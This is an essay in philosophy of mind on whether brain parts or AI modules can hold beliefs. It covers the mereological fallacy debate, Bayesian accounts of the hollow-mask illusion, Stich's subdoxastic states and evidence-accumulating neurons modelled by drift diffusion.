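# Can a Part of a System Hold Beliefs? Brains, Persons and Modular AI

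## The claim that only whole agents hold beliefs

Philosophers of mind disagree about what kind of thing can hold a belief. Almost all accept the sentence "Mary believes it is raining". Some say that "Mary's brain believes it is raining" makes no sense, others that it is a loose but useful way of talking, and a few that it could be literally true. The same disagreement arises when a psychologist writes that the brain tests hypotheses, or when an engineer says that a chess program thinks its queen is in danger.

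A belief is a state of taking something to be true, which normally shows in what its holder says, infers and does. A hypothesis is a claim that someone considers and checks against evidence; in statistics and computing, the word also covers a candidate explanation with a probability or score. The bearer of a belief or hypothesis is the thing we attribute it to. A component is a part that has its own function within a larger system, such as a brain area, a software module or one agent in a team. The dispute is about whether components can be bearers.

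All sides agree that a person could believe nothing without a working brain. In *Minds, Brains, and Capacities*, Glock (2020) defends a version of the claim that only whole animals hold beliefs. He separates two easily confused theses, that the brain does the thinking and that thinking takes place in the brain. He also distinguishes a strong view, that only the brain and its parts think, from a weak view, that they think as well as the person. The American philosophers Daniel Dennett and John Searle both defended the weak view, and most of the debate has been about that view.

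### From Aristotle's soul to the neuroscientist's brain

In *On the Soul* (*De Anima*), Aristotle considered whether the soul itself moves when a person grows angry or afraid. He thought it as inexact to say that the soul is angry as to say that it weaves webs or builds houses, and better to say that the man pities, learns or thinks with his soul. Bennett, a neuroscientist, and Hacker, a philosopher, call this "Aristotle's principle" in *Reply to Professor Dennett and Professor Searle* (2006). They are the best-known modern defenders of the claim that only whole agents hold beliefs. They take the soul in Aristotle to be a set of powers, so that doing something with one's soul is like doing something with one's talents.

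Carter disputes this reading of the passage in *Does the Soul Weave?*, arguing that Aristotle only wanted to block the inference from "the soul grows angry" to "the soul is in motion", and that Aristotle thought it true that the soul weaves and builds. Elsewhere, Aristotle writes freely that the soul knows and understands. If Carter is right, Aristotle was not a forerunner of the modern claim, but the argument for that claim is unaffected because none of its premises comes from him.

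The premises come from Ludwig Wittgenstein. In §281 of his *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), an imagined critic asks whether his view amounts to saying that there is no pain without pain-behaviour. Wittgenstein answers, in a passage quoted in *Hauptli's Lecture Supplement on Wittgenstein's Philosophical Investigations* (2012), that his view is instead that we can say only of a living human being, and of "what resembles (behaves like) a living human being", that it has sensations. He then extends the remark to seeing and being blind, hearing and being deaf, and being conscious and being unconscious. A stone neither sees nor is blind, and Wittgenstein's point is about which things either word could apply to.

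Anthony Kenny turned this remark against psychology in his 1971 paper "The Homunculus Fallacy". He complained of the "reckless application of human-being predicates to insufficiently human-like objects" (quoted in Glock), above all the brain. Kenny argued that if we suppose Mary's brain infers, we then want to know how a mass of neurons could infer anything. The theorist finds no convincing answer and ends up imagining a homunculus, a little person in the head who does the inferring. The homunculus is absurd, in Kenny's view, and it also explains nothing, because we would still have to explain how it infers.

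Bennett and Hacker took up the charge in *Philosophical Foundations of Neuroscience* (2003; second edition, Bennett and Hacker 2022). They renamed the mistake the mereological fallacy, after mereology, the logic of parts and wholes. The fallacy is to ascribe to a part of a creature what one can intelligibly ascribe only to the whole creature. They changed the name because they found that neuroscientists would dismiss the homunculus as childish and then ascribe psychological attributes to the brain. They see this habit as a leftover from Descartes, whose followers in neuroscience gave up the immaterial mind but assigned its attributes to the brain. Schaal (2005), in *Naming Our Concerns about Neuroscience*, sums up their verdict that neuroscientific theory remains largely dualistic, even though neuroscientists equate the mind with the workings of the brain.

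In their reply to critics, Bennett and Hacker point out that an aeroplane flies but its engines do not, and that a clock keeps time but its fusee (the cone-shaped pulley that evens out the pull of the spring) does not. These comparisons show that some properties belong only to wholes, but not that belief is one of them.

### Why "fallacy" is a loose word

A fallacy is ordinarily an invalid argument, so the single sentence "Mary's brain believes it is raining" is not strictly a fallacy. Smit and Hacker (2014) concede this in *Seven misconceptions about the mereological fallacy*. They call ascribing a belief to a brain an illicit predication, and a fallacy only loosely, because it leads people into invalid arguments.

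Glock thinks that the label is still misleading, because Bennett and Hacker's charge is one of nonsense rather than falsehood. "Mary's brain weighs ten kilograms" is false, but we know what would make it true. On their view, "Mary's brain believes it is raining" has no literal meaning, so it is neither true nor false and cannot be the conclusion of any argument, good or bad. Kenny's name for the mistake fits no better. If only human-like things can infer, then "there is something human-like in the brain" follows validly from "the brain infers". Kenny legitimately reduced a view to absurdity, but he did not expose a fallacy.

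The word "mereological" is also inaccurate. Bennett and Hacker accept as literally true that Mary's hand can hurt and her head can itch, so no general rule bars us from applying psychological words to an animal's parts as well as to the whole. They also withhold such words from plants and computers, which are not parts of animals. Glock concludes that they are really alleging a category mistake, which is applying a word to something that is not even a candidate for it. Their principle is that psychological words which apply only to whole animals do not apply intelligibly to the parts. This is true but trivial, since "apply only" here means "apply intelligibly only". The principle doesn't help us decide which words apply only to whole animals, so someone still has to show that "believe" is one of them, given that "hurt" is not.

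According to Glock, those who ascribe thought to the brain use an inference to the best explanation. Mary thinks, and they argue that the best account of how she does it is that some part of her thinks. They do not rely on a general rule about parts and wholes either.

### The argument in three premises

Glock reconstructs the argument needed to support the charge of nonsense, and his version covers all psychological words. Applied to "believes", it has three premises, and the conclusion follows in two steps.

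1. The criterial premise: it makes sense to say that a thing believes something only if the thing can satisfy the criteria for believing.
2. The behavioural premise: those criteria consist in human behaviour, or behaviour resembling it, on the part of the thing in question.
3. From these two it follows that only something capable of human-like behaviour can meaningfully count as believing or failing to believe.
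4. The differentialist premise: neither the brain nor any part of it can engage in human-like behaviour.
5. It follows that "the brain believes" is meaningless.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects its conclusion must reject a premise. Searle attacks the first two. Dennett accepts Wittgenstein's remark but denies the differentialist premise. He holds that brain parts behave enough like people for us to say that they believe in a reduced sense, a view known as graded attribution. Carrie Figdor defends literalism, the view that psychological verbs apply to neurons in the same sense as to people. She argues that scientists' statements about what neurons do are true and therefore make sense, so the argument must fail somewhere. She doesn't single out a premise, but the criterial premise fits worst with her theory of meaning, which allows discoveries to correct our grounds for applying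 a word.

A criterion, in Wittgenstein's sense, is evidence whose link to a predicate is part of what the predicate means. Smoke is evidence of fire because experience has taught us that the two go together. By contrast, someone who had never grasped that groaning and clutching a limb count in favour of "he is in pain" would not know what "pain" means. Glock distinguishes the criterial premise from verificationism, the largely abandoned doctrine that a sentence has meaning only if we can check it, by requiring only that someone be able to say what the evidence would be, not that anyone be able to obtain it. He considers the alternative of giving bare truth conditions, such as "the brain satisfies the word 'thinks' if and only if it thinks", and objects that this would teach nobody the word and offers no standard for using it correctly. Neuroscientists who speak of thinking brains meet the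 criterial premise's requirement because they offer data about neural activity as evidence. The behavioural premise concerns whether this is the right kind of evidence.

Searle's main objection is that Bennett and Hacker confuse the evidence for a mental state with the state itself. A doctor may judge from a patient's wincing that she is in pain, but she could be in pain without wincing. If Searle is right, behaviour helps us find out about minds but does not settle which things have them, so a brain might hold beliefs even though brains do not behave.

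Bennett and Hacker agree with most of this and say they are surprised that Searle thought otherwise. They accept that people can be in pain without showing it, and they explicitly reject behaviourism. They claim that we can say of a being, truly or falsely, that it is in pain only if it makes sense to describe that being as behaving in a way that exhibits pain. They compare such behavioural criteria to the rules of tennis, which are separate from whether anyone is playing and from the conditions that make a game worth playing. For example, the rules do not mention gravity, although nobody would try to play on the moon.

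Hacker and his co-authors call behaviour a "constitutive" ground for psychological words. Glock points out a difficulty. Pain can occur without pain-behaviour, so the behaviour is not necessary for pain and cannot even partly constitute it. He concludes that the meaning of the word "pain", rather than pain itself, depends on there being some behaviour that counts as showing pain. Which behaviour counts varies with the creature, the occasion and the creature's other beliefs and desires. If neurologists began to call people intelligent on the basis of brain data alone, regardless of what those people could do, the word "intelligent" would have changed its meaning.

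This seems a good but limited answer to Searle. His objection would refute someone who identified belief with behaviour, but Bennett and Hacker do not. The answer will not persuade a reader who thinks that a word can refer to a hidden state and apply wherever that state occurs, whatever tests we use for it. The two camps mainly disagree about whether words can work this way, which is a question more for the theory of meaning than for neuroscience. Even if Glock is right, the first two premises defeat only the strong view that nothing but the brain thinks, and leave open the possibility that brains hold beliefs as well as people.

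Searle's second objection is that the brain is part of a person's body and not part of the person, so no confusion of part with whole arises. Bennett and Hacker call this a red herring, because Mary's brain is as much a part of the human being she is as her arms are. Searle himself holds that people are embodied brains. Bennett and Hacker reply that an embodied brain would weigh about three pounds, stand seven inches tall and not have a brain.

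The argument therefore depends mostly on the differentialist premise. A child who sees the cat run under the sofa and goes to look for it shows that she thinks the cat is there. No part of her brain can walk to the sofa or look puzzled when the cat is gone. Glock adds that neurons do not act on beliefs together with desires, show surprise when a prediction fails, avow what they believe or consider other people's objections to it. They do behave in the sense of causing changes, but so does any inanimate substance. Unlike the other two premises, this one is largely a claim about what certain things do. It is hard to doubt for single neurons, but anyone extending it to other kinds of components has to check it again, since a component that answers questions in English, for instance, does some of the things on Glock's list.

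The brain can play a role in thinking even if it does not hold beliefs. Bennett and Hacker say that it is no more an organ of thought than an organ of locomotion. You can see digestion by opening a stomach, they argue, but you see thinking by watching a chess player, not her brain. Glock disagrees, arguing that the brain's processes are the immediate causal condition of thinking and that there is nothing wrong with saying we think with our brains. This does not imply that our brains themselves think, just as saying we run with our legs does not imply that our legs run on their own.

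### Three accounts of believing

How the differentialist premise fares with other components depends partly on what believing is. Philosophers have offered three main accounts.

On the first, dispositional account, a belief is a disposition to act and speak. For Mary to believe that it is raining is for her to be ready to take an umbrella, to say yes when asked whether it is wet out, and to be surprised by a dry pavement. Glock's "capacity approach", which treats a mind as a set of abilities, is close to this. It distinguishes an ability from its possessor and from its vehicle, the physical structure that sustains it. Mary possesses the ability and her brain is the vehicle. The dispositional account counts against attributing beliefs to brain areas, since they do not act or speak in these ways, but it would allow beliefs in any component that had enough of the right dispositions of its own.

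On the second account, a belief is an internal representation with a particular role. Something inside Mary represents rain. Perception produces it, it combines with other representations in inference, and together with her desires it leads her to act. What Glock describes as orthodox cognitive science takes this view, treating thinking as computation over representations in the brain. This does not imply that the brain is what believes. Mary's belief may consist in a representation in her brain and still be Mary's, just as a signed promise is the signer's although the ink is on the paper. The account does give investigators a reason to look inside a system for its beliefs, and if a representation plays its whole role within one component, that component has some claim to hold the belief.

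On the third account, something has whatever beliefs the best interpretation of its behaviour assigns to it. Dennett's "intentional stance" is the leading example. Hornsby (2000), in *Personal and Sub-Personal*, describes it as a stance towards something that we understand by the norms of reason and take to be moved by reasons. Mary believes that it is raining if supposing so makes the best sense of her behaviour. The account does not restrict belief to people or to whole agents. It is the most permissive of the three, but what qualifies as a believer depends on how much an interpretation must achieve to count as the best.

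### Levels of description and kinds of information

Dennett also gave the debate the terms "personal level" and "subpersonal level", in *Content and Consciousness* (1969). At the personal level we describe what a person thinks, feels and does, and explain it by her reasons. For example, Mary took the umbrella because she thought it was raining and wanted to stay dry. At the subpersonal level we describe the workings of her parts, such as the signals that travelled from her brain to her arm muscles.

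The distinction between the personal and subpersonal levels is more than one between wholes and parts. Hornsby points out that a mass of gas and its molecules are also a whole and its parts, and can be explained at two levels, but neither explanation involves reasons. She reads the early Dennett as holding that moving to the subpersonal level changes the subject, so we cannot use nerves to explain again what we have already explained by reasons. She thinks Dennett later abandoned this position. Bennett and Hacker deny that they had this distinction in mind, since keeping time is a wholly mechanical process and still belongs to the clock as a whole. There are therefore two separate objections to "Mary's visual cortex believes it is raining". Bennett and Hacker will say that it attributes the belief to the wrong thing, and a follower of the early Dennett will say that it mixes two kinds of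 explanation.

Such mixing is easy because the word "information" has two senses. Semantic information is what a subject can know or believe, for instance that it is raining. Engineering information concerns statistical relations between signals, such as how probable a signal was and how many alternatives there were to it. Neurons in Mary's auditory system may fire in a pattern that varies reliably with the sound of rain, and an experimenter can measure how much engineering information the pattern carries. To say that the neurons have been told something is a further claim. Bennett and Hacker accuse the biologist J. Z. Young of missing the difference when he wrote that the brain contains knowledge just as books do. They observe that a botanist can learn a tree's history from its trunk, but that this does not mean anyone has encoded the history there. Their comparison shows that measuring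 engineering information cannot settle whether a part of a brain possesses semantic information, though it does not prove that no part ever does.

### Computers and systems made of modules

Bennett and Hacker also deny that computers have beliefs, but on different grounds. A computer is not part of an animal, so saying that it thinks is not a mereological fallacy. They still consider the claim mistaken, and they call anyone who both takes the brain for a computer and ascribes thought to it "doubly mistaken". Glock reports that they apply Wittgenstein's remark here because they think computers do not behave enough like human beings. In their reply to Dennett and Searle, they add that calculating in the literal sense requires grasping concepts, knowing and following rules, and understanding operations, which computers "do not and cannot" do. On their view, we store information in a computer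 as we do in a filing cabinet, and we get results from it as we used to from a slide rule, without anyone or anything calculating.

In §359, as Hauptli quotes it, Wittgenstein asks whether a machine could think or be in pain, and says that the human body comes as close as possible to being such a machine. In §360 he denies that "a machine can't think" is an empirical statement.

The slide-rule comparison dates from 2006. It suits the machines of that time better than a program that holds a conversation, takes questions about its answers and withdraws a claim when someone points out an error. The behavioural test can at least be applied to such a program. Glock himself allowed in 2020 that the rules for psychological words may have changed to some extent for computers and non-human animals, though not for organs, plants or micro-organisms. The second reason, about grasping concepts, also depends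 on the behavioural test. One can always ask whether a program that produces the right sentences understands any of them, but Bennett and Hacker also hold that we see from a creature's activities whether it has a capacity. On their view, then, the test of whether a machine grasps a concept has to lie in what the machine does.

Modular AI, which is built from components with separate functions, therefore raises the questions of whether the whole system can hold beliefs and whether a part can. Answering one does not settle the other. Mary clearly holds beliefs, so only her parts are in doubt. With a machine, it is also doubtful whether the whole holds beliefs, so pointing to the whole as the proper believer is not enough to rule out beliefs in a module. If a module conversed and drew inferences while the rest of the system only supplied it with power and data, the module would be a better candidate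 for holding beliefs than the whole.

Whatever the case, biological or artificial, there are three things to ask.

The first question is what would show that the proposed bearer has the belief. The evidence has to concern the bearer itself, not just a larger thing that contains it. Mary's umbrella is evidence about Mary, so anyone who ascribes the belief to her auditory cortex has to say what the cortex does, or could do, that would count for or against the ascription.

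The second question is whether the state combines with the bearer's other states in inference. If Mary believes that it is raining and that rain makes the path slippery, she can conclude that the path is slippery, and if she wants to avoid a fall, she will take the road. A state that triggers one fixed response and affects nothing else does not combine with other states in this way. The question fits most obviously with the representational account, but it also matters on the dispositional one, because what Mary's belief disposes her to do depends on what else she believes and wants.

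The third question is whether attributing a belief explains anything that a mechanical description leaves out. Bennett and Hacker argue that saying a thermostat "sort of believes" the room is too hot adds nothing to engineering. By contrast, Mary's belief that it is raining explains why she picks up an umbrella, calls off a picnic and shouts to a neighbour about the washing, even though the muscle contractions involved have very little in common.

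## The visual system described as a hypothesis tester

In the 1860s the German scientist Hermann von Helmholtz proposed that seeing is a kind of reasoning we do without noticing. The image in an eye could have more than one cause, since a small object nearby and a large one far away can produce the same image. The eyes also cannot signal that a thing is heavy, hot or poisonous. According to Gregory (1997), in *Knowledge in perception and illusion*, Helmholtz thought we infer such properties unconsciously from the eyes' signals and from what we have learned about objects. The inference is inductive, so it can go wrong when an object is unusual. Kiefer, in *Literal Perceptual Inference*, points out that Helmholtz questioned whether a perception is a "conclusion" in the same ordinary sense as the result of conscious reasoning.

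Richard Gregory, a British psychologist, went further and called perceptions hypotheses, for example in "Perceptions as Hypotheses" (1980). Like a scientific hypothesis, a perception goes beyond the data. Someone who sees a table takes it to be hard, although hardness has no effect on the eye. Perceptions also anticipate events, since nerve signals arrive late and a perceiver who relied on them alone would always be a little behind. Gregory's main opponents were followers of the American psychologist James J. Gibson, who held that the light reaching the eye contains enough information for us to see without stored knowledge. Gregory replied that this leaves it unclear how anyone recognises a new kind of object, such as a telephone. He also drew on illusions, which Gibson tended to deny. When someone whose eyes and nerves are working normally still makes a systematic mistake, it is a clue to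 the assumptions behind her perception.

Predictive processing, a more recent neuroscientific theory, proposes a mechanism for all this. Dewhurst's *Folk Psychology and the Bayesian Brain* summarises the version that the philosophers Andy Clark and Jakob Hohwy defend. On this view, the brain is a hierarchy in which each level predicts the activity in the level below. The difference between predicted and actual activity, the prediction error, goes back up and alters the higher level's next prediction. The lowest level predicts the input from the senses, and the highest perhaps only very general regularities. An error's effect depends on the precision, or expected reliability, of the signals involved. In 1999 Rao and Ballard built a small neural network on this plan and trained it on thousands of patches from five natural scenes. Its first level came to respond to edges and bars and its second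 to combinations of them, although the patches had no labels for either.

The theory's supporters have extended it from vision to action, emotion, psychiatric illness and much else. In *Unification by Fiat*, Litwin and Miłkowski (2020) complain that these supporters seldom test their models against rival explanations. The complaint concerns the claim that one theory explains the whole mind. The description of vision as hypothesis testing is older and does not depend on that claim.

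### The hollow mask in numbers

Gregory's most striking example is the inside of a mask. A viewer who looks into the hollow side from across a room sees an ordinary face with the nose pointing towards her. The illusion persists with both eyes open, although the differences between the two eyes' images indicate a hollow. It is strongest for a typical face and weaker for an upside-down one. If the mask rotates, it appears to rotate in the opposite direction. When she comes within about a metre, she sees the hollow instead.

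Bayes's rule gives one account of how this could happen. It combines a prior, the probability of a hypothesis before the new evidence, with likelihoods, which are the probabilities of getting that evidence if each hypothesis is true. Let the prior that a face is convex be 0.999, since hollow faces are very rare. Let the probability of the signals now coming from the eyes be 0.2 if the face is convex and 0.8 if it is hollow. These numbers are illustrative, not measurements. Multiplying prior by likelihood gives:

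- convex: 0.999 × 0.2 = 0.1998
- hollow: 0.001 × 0.8 = 0.0008

The posterior, or updated probability, that the face is convex is 0.1998 divided by the sum of the two, 0.2006, which is about 0.996. The evidence favours "hollow" by four to one, but it barely lowers the probability of "convex" because the prior favours "convex" by 999 to one.

To overturn the prior, the evidence would have to favour "hollow" by about a thousand to one. Five independent cues, each favouring "hollow" by four to one, would be just enough, because together they favour it by 1,024 to one and lower the posterior for "convex" to 0.49. This fits the face's flip to hollow at close range, where the two eyes' images differ more. Gregory suggested using the distance at which the face flips to compare the strength of the signals with that of the stored knowledge.

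The calculation shows how a sensible procedure could produce the illusion. It doesn't show that anything in the brain carries out the procedure, since other numbers would have made the answer "hollow". Gregory reports that the neuroscientist Horace Barlow preferred a different explanation, based on redundancies in the signals from the eyes.

Suppose the viewer has already walked round the mask and put her hand in it. She knows it is hollow, but from across the room she still sees it as convex. If her own knowledge supplied the prior, the probability of "convex" would start at, say, 0.001, and the same evidence would lower it to about 0.00025. What she sees matches the figure of 0.996, while what she thinks matches 0.00025. The "hypothesis" that the face is convex is therefore not her belief about the mask.

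Gregory concluded that conceptual and perceptual knowledge are largely separate, and he saw advantages in this. We have to see things within a fraction of a second, while we may take years to make up our minds about them. If our beliefs fixed what we saw, we also couldn't see anything we thought impossible. In *Brainy mind* he attributes perceptual hypotheses to the brain, and takes their disagreement with conceptual ones as a sign that the brain is modular. The brain is the obvious candidate for holding a hypothesis that the viewer doesn't hold.

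### Whether the hypothesis is anyone's

Bennett and Hacker reject that candidate. They name Helmholtz, Gregory and the neurobiologist Colin Blakemore as defenders of the idea that perceptions are hypotheses of the brain, and say that it leads to questions with no answer. They apply the criterial argument of the previous section to hypotheses in the everyday sense. They write that "the perceiver is also the actor", and on their view the viewer, not her visual cortex, frames a hypothesis, doubts it and tests it by moving closer to the mask or touching it.

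Bennett and Hacker's objection seems right about hypotheses in the everyday sense. But a hypothesis in the statistical sense can have a probability without anyone entertaining it. Gregory's comparison with science requires only that something in the brain goes beyond the data and changes when the data conflict with it. The objection does not apply to that claim, but it does count against his saying that the hypothesis is the brain's, if he means that the brain holds it the way a scientist holds a hypothesis.

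Kiefer also disagrees with Bennett and Hacker. He holds that perception is inference in the full sense, but he attributes the inference to the person. He starts from the philosopher Gilbert Harman's account of inference as revising one's whole view to make it more coherent, while changing as little of it as possible. The process need not be conscious or deliberate. Someone can give up on a problem, take a nap and wake with the solution, and Kiefer thinks the obvious explanation is that she went on reasoning in her sleep. Paul Boghossian, another philosopher, holds that the thinker must also take her premises to support her conclusion. Kiefer answers that a regular disposition to move from the premises to the conclusion is enough, provided that such moves tend to lead from truths to truths. A stricter rule would exclude animals that seem to reason but cannot reflect on their reasoning.

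His other main argument is that working models of perception do what Harman describes. One is a network that Hinton and Sejnowski designed in 1983. Each unit represents a proposition as true when it is on and false when it is off. The input units represent pieces of sensory evidence, and the rest represent hypotheses that would explain that evidence. A unit adds up the weighted signals from its neighbours and a fixed bias, and an S-shaped function converts the total into the probability that the unit switches on. Kiefer says this updating is equivalent to Bayesian inference.

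In the mask example, we can write the odds as logarithms. A "convex" unit is given a bias of 6.9, the natural logarithm of 999. Evidence of four to one against adds −1.4, so the total is 5.5. The function 1/(1 + e^−5.5) then gives 0.996, as before. A machine can get the Bayesian answer just by adding up its inputs, without a homunculus to do the sum. A computer model cannot show whether the cortex works this way.

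Kiefer's view has trouble with the viewer who knows that the mask is hollow. If she, the whole person, draws the perceptual inference, then that knowledge should be among her premises, and the result should be near 0.00025. Kiefer denies that perceptual inference is confined to a module, and cites evidence that the orbitofrontal cortex, which he counts among the higher cognitive areas, influences other regions while people recognise objects. But this evidence shows only that higher areas have some influence, and the illusion persists because this particular knowledge has too little influence or none. He also allows inference from things we accept without believing, as when we suppose something for the sake of argument. That doesn't fit the mask well either, because we can drop a supposition when we like, but the viewer can't stop seeing the face as convex.

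In *Is Neurolaw Conceptually Confused?*, Levy (2014) defends ascribing some psychological states to the brain against the legal scholars Michael Pardo and Dennis Patterson, who apply Bennett and Hacker's charge to the use of brain science in court. They argue that if the brain stored a memory as a record, its owner would have to remember how to find and read the record, so the theory would presuppose the memory it was meant to explain. Levy replies that this regress starts only if the part has the same power we are trying to explain. Neuroscientists explain remembering by simpler mechanisms, and those by still simpler ones, until they reach neurons that only fire or don't. He says that circuits of neurons may have glimmerings of thought or perception, and that modules made of such circuits have some psychological properties outright. He would say, for example, that a module decides when it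 settles between alternatives open to it.

This deals with the regress, as the 1983 network illustrates, since none of its units perceives a face. But an explanation might avoid the regress and still use the word "belief" for something that is not a belief. In a separate argument about meaning, Levy says that we first pick out memory by what people do, just as we first picked out water as the stuff in rivers and lakes. He says scientists may then discover what memory is and correct our original tests for it. Bennett and Hacker would say that this changes the meaning of the word "memory".

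Yet Levy himself hesitates to say that the visual system has beliefs. He argues that the states of its lower levels represent things, because they can be correct or incorrect. But unlike beliefs, they are not sensitive to information from other domains, so he thinks we should call them representations and say how they differ from beliefs. He would avoid the word "belief" because of what these states are like, but he does not think that using it would be a fallacy.

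*Are mental dysfunctions autonomous from brain dysfunctions?* (Jurjako, 2024) discusses a case similar to the mask. The psychiatric theorist Jerome Wakefield imagines a gosling that hatches in front of a fox and follows it as if it were its mother. The gosling's neurons are working normally, and only the content of its representation is wrong. Wakefield infers that the gosling has a psychological dysfunction but no brain dysfunction. Jurjako objects that this assumes, without argument, that we must describe brain dysfunctions without mentioning content. If he is right, we can say that something in the viewer's brain misrepresents the mask, and leave open whether any part of the brain has a false belief about it.

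Another response is that "belief" is used here as a technical term from Bayesian theory, where it means a probability assigned to a state of affairs. On this reading, "the visual system believes that the mask is convex" means that some neural activity encodes a probability distribution with most of its weight on convex shapes. This could be true even if the brain held no beliefs in the ordinary sense. Bennett and Hacker would object even to "encodes", because they think a code requires people who have agreed on its conventions. A neuroscientist could instead say that the activity varies with the probability and that later processing depends on that activity.

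Dewhurst lists several differences between such distributions and everyday beliefs. We usually count a person as either believing something or not, while a distribution spreads probability over many possibilities. Lower-level distributions concern edges and gradients of light, about which most people have no beliefs. The same predictions also help to produce action, which we ordinarily explain partly by desires. Higher-level predictions are more like everyday beliefs. In Hohwy's example, a cat walks behind an obstacle, and different parts of it are visible at different times. A high-level prediction of a whole cat explains the changing glimpses, and "there is a cat behind that" is something a person could believe.

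It is easy to confuse the technical sense of "belief" with the everyday one. Litwin and Miłkowski mention a theory that explains persistent religious belief by a reduced ability to update high-level Bayesian beliefs. A theorist still has to explain how a probability distribution in the brain gives rise to a person's conviction, but using the same word for both makes the explanation look complete. Litwin and Miłkowski add that people's opinions often change in ways that Bayes's rule would not predict.

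Still, probability alone can't separate the two senses. A person can be 70 per cent sure that it will rain, and that is a state of hers in the ordinary sense. The two senses must differ in what else the state does.

### Stich's two marks of belief

The American philosopher Stephen Stich proposed such a difference in *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States* (1978). He calls psychological states "subdoxastic" if they help to cause our beliefs without being beliefs themselves. One of his examples comes from the vision scientist Béla Julesz, who showed people two copies of a random pattern of black and white dots, one copy to each eye. People saw no depth when the copies were identical, but if Julesz had shifted a section of one copy sideways, they saw that section float in front of the rest or behind it. Something in them must have measured the mismatch between the two images, but they were aware only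 of the depth and could not say why they saw it.

Another of Stich's examples is an experiment in which the psychologist Eckhard Hess showed men two photographs of the same girl, one of them altered to enlarge her pupils. The men found her more attractive in that one but generally could not say how the two differed. Stich's third example is that a speaker can tell that a sentence is ungrammatical without being able to state the rule it breaks, even if his brain somehow stores the rule.

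According to Stich, beliefs differ from these states in two ways. The first is access. A normal, cooperative adult who believes something will generally say so when asked, and she can become conscious of what she believes. The second is what he calls inferential integration. Given suitable further beliefs, almost any belief can lead to almost any other, whereas a subdoxastic state leads to only a few beliefs, and few beliefs, if any, can lead to it.

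Stich uses the grammar example to show what integration means. Suppose a man's brain stores a certain rule, and he believes that if this is a rule of his language, then the linguist Noam Chomsky is badly mistaken. He will not conclude that Chomsky is mistaken, though a linguist who consciously believed in the rule would conclude this at once. Chomsky said that speakers "cognize" such rules. Bennett and Hacker observe that people cannot say what they cognize, do not recognise it when told and never forget it, and they doubt that "cognize" is a useful extension of "know". Stich could agree that cognizing is neither knowledge nor belief and still think psychologists need a word for it.

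Harman had argued for the opposite conclusion. He thought that perceivers use stimulation of the retina to infer how far away things are. Because they use the stimulation as people use beliefs in inference, he saw some reason to say that they believe it. Stich accepts that such processes may well be inferences but rejects the assumption that only beliefs can take part in inference. The dispute is about more than words, because psychologists who called the stimulation a belief would need a new term for the states that people can report and reason with freely.

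Seeing the mask involves several states, and the two marks don't give the same result for all of them. The measurement of the difference between the two eyes' images fails both, since the viewer can't report it and it affects little besides perceived depth. The stored assumption that faces are convex is like a rule of grammar. The viewer may also believe that faces are convex, but that is a different state, because she readily makes an exception for this mask and her visual system does not.

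The convex appearance is harder to classify. She is aware of it and can describe it, unlike the measurement. But if we ask her whether the mask is convex, she says no. She will say only that "it looks convex", which expresses a true belief about her experience. The appearance therefore meets only part of the first mark, because she is aware of it but does not assent to it. A post on the Brains blog, also called *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, separates the two marks with an imaginary case in which someone is ready to judge a rule of grammar true but does not use it in further inference. The viewer's case is different because she isn't ready to judge that the mask is convex.

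The second mark gives a clearer result. She may believe that water would run off a convex mask and collect in a hollow one. If so, she expects water poured into this mask to collect, even though the mask looks convex. Her knowledge that it is hollow doesn't correct the appearance either. The appearance does have effects within vision, because a turning mask that looks convex also seems to turn the wrong way. This is the narrow range of effects that Stich describes. A viewer who hasn't been told about the trick will come to believe that the face is convex. That belief is hers, and the subdoxastic state is one of its causes.

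Kiefer is not persuaded by these marks. He replies that a restricted role in inference is still a role, and that early visual states would have a restricted one anyway because their content concerns particular things as they appear from one spot. He adds that we are often aware of edges and shapes, though not of assumptions such as that light comes from above. His first reply supports his claim that perception is inference, which Stich largely grants, but it doesn't show that the states are beliefs. The appeal to content fails for the mask, because a person could easily believe "that face is convex" and use that belief in all sorts of reasoning. The convex appearance has the same content, yet after she learns that the mask is hollow, she no longer reasons from that appearance about the mask.

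If we say only that the viewer's visual system represents the mask as convex, we can explain why it looks convex to her, why it seems to turn the wrong way and why telling her the truth doesn't change what she sees. Calling the appearance a belief would lead us to expect her to tell a friend that the mask is convex, or to try to pick it up by the nose, and she does neither.

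## Neurons described as weighing evidence

Neuroscientists often say that single cells in the brain, not just the visual system as a whole, weigh evidence. This language comes largely from experiments in which monkeys watched moving dots. In *Neural Basis of a Perceptual Decision in the Parietal Cortex (Area LIP)*, Shadlen and Newsome (2001) trained two rhesus monkeys to judge which of two opposite directions a cloud of dots was moving in. Each dot reappeared a twentieth of a second later, either shifted in the common direction or at a random place. The experimenters made the task harder by lowering the coherence, the proportion of dots that shifted together. At about 15 per cent coherence, the monkeys were right 82 per cent of the time. They watched for half a second to two seconds, waited for a signal, then reported the direction by looking at one of two targets, and received a drink if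 they were correct.

Shadlen and Newsome recorded from the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), in the parietal cortex. They chose cells that fire while a monkey is preparing to look at one particular place. They put one target in that place and kept the other target and the dots outside it. A cell's firing increased when the dots moved towards its own target and fell when they moved away from that target. The increase was sooner and stronger when the coherence was high. The firing predicted which target the monkey would choose, even when the monkey got the direction wrong.

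Shadlen and Newsome concluded that LIP accumulates sensory signals that bear on where to look next. In *The Neurophysiology of Decision Making as a Window on Cognition*, Shadlen and Gold (2004) wrote that the neural activity behind such decisions accumulates a "weight of evidence" for or against each alternative. Accumulation is useful because cells in the middle temporal area (MT), which respond to the motion itself, fire noisily. In *The Physics of Optimal Decision Making*, Bogacz, Brown and colleagues point out that a decision based on MT activity at a single instant would be inaccurate. Adding up the activity over time averages out much of the noise.

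### The drift-diffusion model

Researchers usually describe this adding up with the drift-diffusion model:

dx = v dt + s dW

Here x is the evidence accumulated so far, positive if it favours "right" and negative if it favours "left", and dx is its change over a short time dt. The drift rate v is the average speed at which evidence comes in, so it is larger when more dots move together. W is a Wiener process, a mathematical idealisation of random jitter. Its change dW over dt is a random number with mean zero and variance dt, and s sets the size of the noise. The process starts at x = 0 and ends when x reaches one of two bounds, +a for "right" or −a for "left".

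Suppose the dots are moving right, and v, a and s all equal 1, with time in seconds. The probability that x reaches the correct bound first is 1/(1 + e^(−2va/s²)) = 1/(1 + e^−2), or about 88 per cent. The mean decision time is (a/v) tanh(va/s²) = tanh(1), or about 0.76 seconds. Moving the bounds out to 2 and −2 raises accuracy to 98 per cent but increases the mean decision time to 1.93 seconds, so the animal has to decide more slowly to be more accurate.

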